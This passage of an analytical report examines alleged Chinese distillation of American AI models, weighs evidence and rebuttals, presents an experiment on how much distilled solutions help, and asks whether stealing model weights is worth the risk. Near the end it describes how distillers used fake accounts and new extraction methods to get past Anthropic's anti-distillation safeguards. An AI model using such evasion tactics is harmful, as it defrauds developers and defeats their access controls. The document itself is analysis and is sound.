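Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that they lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). In its reply to the American agencies, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide and accused American AI companies of putting unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements.

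A government can defend distillation in general and deny that its companies did it through fraud without contradicting itself. But neither statement addressed the specific allegations about fake accounts.

Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told the state-owned Global Times that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" that competitors were climbing (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it supports restrictions on selling chips to China. Both are reasons to want independent confirmation of its figures, but not to think it invented them.

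Lohn said it was uncertain whether distillation broke American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. A developer that can get what it needs through distillation runs much less legal risk than one that steals weights, and its conduct may never appear in a count of trade secret cases.

### How much distillation helps

The White House memo itself said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Outsiders cannot easily measure how far short they fall.

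*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares two versions of a small open model with about 3 billion parameters. One was trained on worked solutions from three commercial models, and the other only on questions and final answers.

| Maths test | Before training | Questions and answers only | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
| MATH, competition problems | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |

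The worked solutions added about 50 percentage points to the student model's score on the easier test but only one to five on the harder one, so the benefit can vary greatly with the task even when the teachers and student are the same. The student was far smaller than the models Chinese companies sell, so the experiment does not show what DeepSeek or Alibaba gained.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from inside the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest improvements. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. The essay says that Zyphra itself distils other models because hiring experts to write examples is expensive and slow.

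A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for this kind of training, and that distillers had also used it to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. So even if reinforcement learning produces most of the gains, some of them may be due to the American model.

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written for Interconnects soon after Anthropic's first report, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed". He added in a later article, *How distillation is used today*, that the best open-weight models could also serve as teachers. If so, cutting off access to Claude and ChatGPT would slow Chinese developers less than the size of the campaigns suggests.

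Mahmood took the steady gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models as evidence that the Chinese models depend on the American ones. He thought a repeated cycle of distilling and releasing explained the gap better than independent innovation did. But a shortage of chips, combined with published research that soon reaches China, could also produce it.

Not every Chinese developer has relied on distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued in June 2026 that independent developers distilled because they lacked data, and that China's technology giants needed it much less. The same month, Anthropic accused Alibaba,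 one of those giants, of distilling Claude. Collecting Claude's answers on that scale suggests that Alibaba found them useful, even if it did not need them.

### Are weights worth the trouble of stealing?

Past theft rates understate the risk if weights are far more valuable than earlier targets, but training costs alone do not show that they are. Mahmood cited an estimate that a single large training run cost as much as $400 million in 2024, and costs have risen since. American prosecutors valued Micron's memory technology, an earlier target, at anywhere from $400 million to $8.75 billion.

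A model's capabilities are a better argument. A memory recipe helps a company make memory chips, but the best models can find flaws in many kinds of software and help with AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it against other targets and to build its own next model. The stolen model would also be an excellent teacher for distillation, because the developer couldn't ban the state's account, slow the answers or hide the reasoning.

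Distillation weakens the case for stealing weights because it gives a company much of the commercial benefit at little risk. The company can also switch quickly to distilling a newer model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief would have to get past the developer's security again for every new model, and that security would probably be tighter if the developer had discovered an earlier theft.

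Thieves may try a harder route even when an easier one exists. Pangang bought DuPont's technology from Walter Liew and allegedly also used hackers against the company. Distillation also requires access to the model, and most outsiders have no access to a restricted model such as Mythos. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it.

If a Chinese company can already query a model, it is probably less likely to steal the weights than past companies were to steal industrial designs they could not get any other way. For a powerful model that its developer has not released, theft rates based on the prosecuted cases probably understate the risk. The most likely thief would be a state hacking group, perhaps with an insider's help, rather than an engineer hoping to start a company.

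Stealing weights would become more attractive if every leading developer blocked distillation. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Distillers have responded to earlier obstacles by finding new ways to extract Claude's reasoning, and at least one has turned to other models. Zhipu tried to distil the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.
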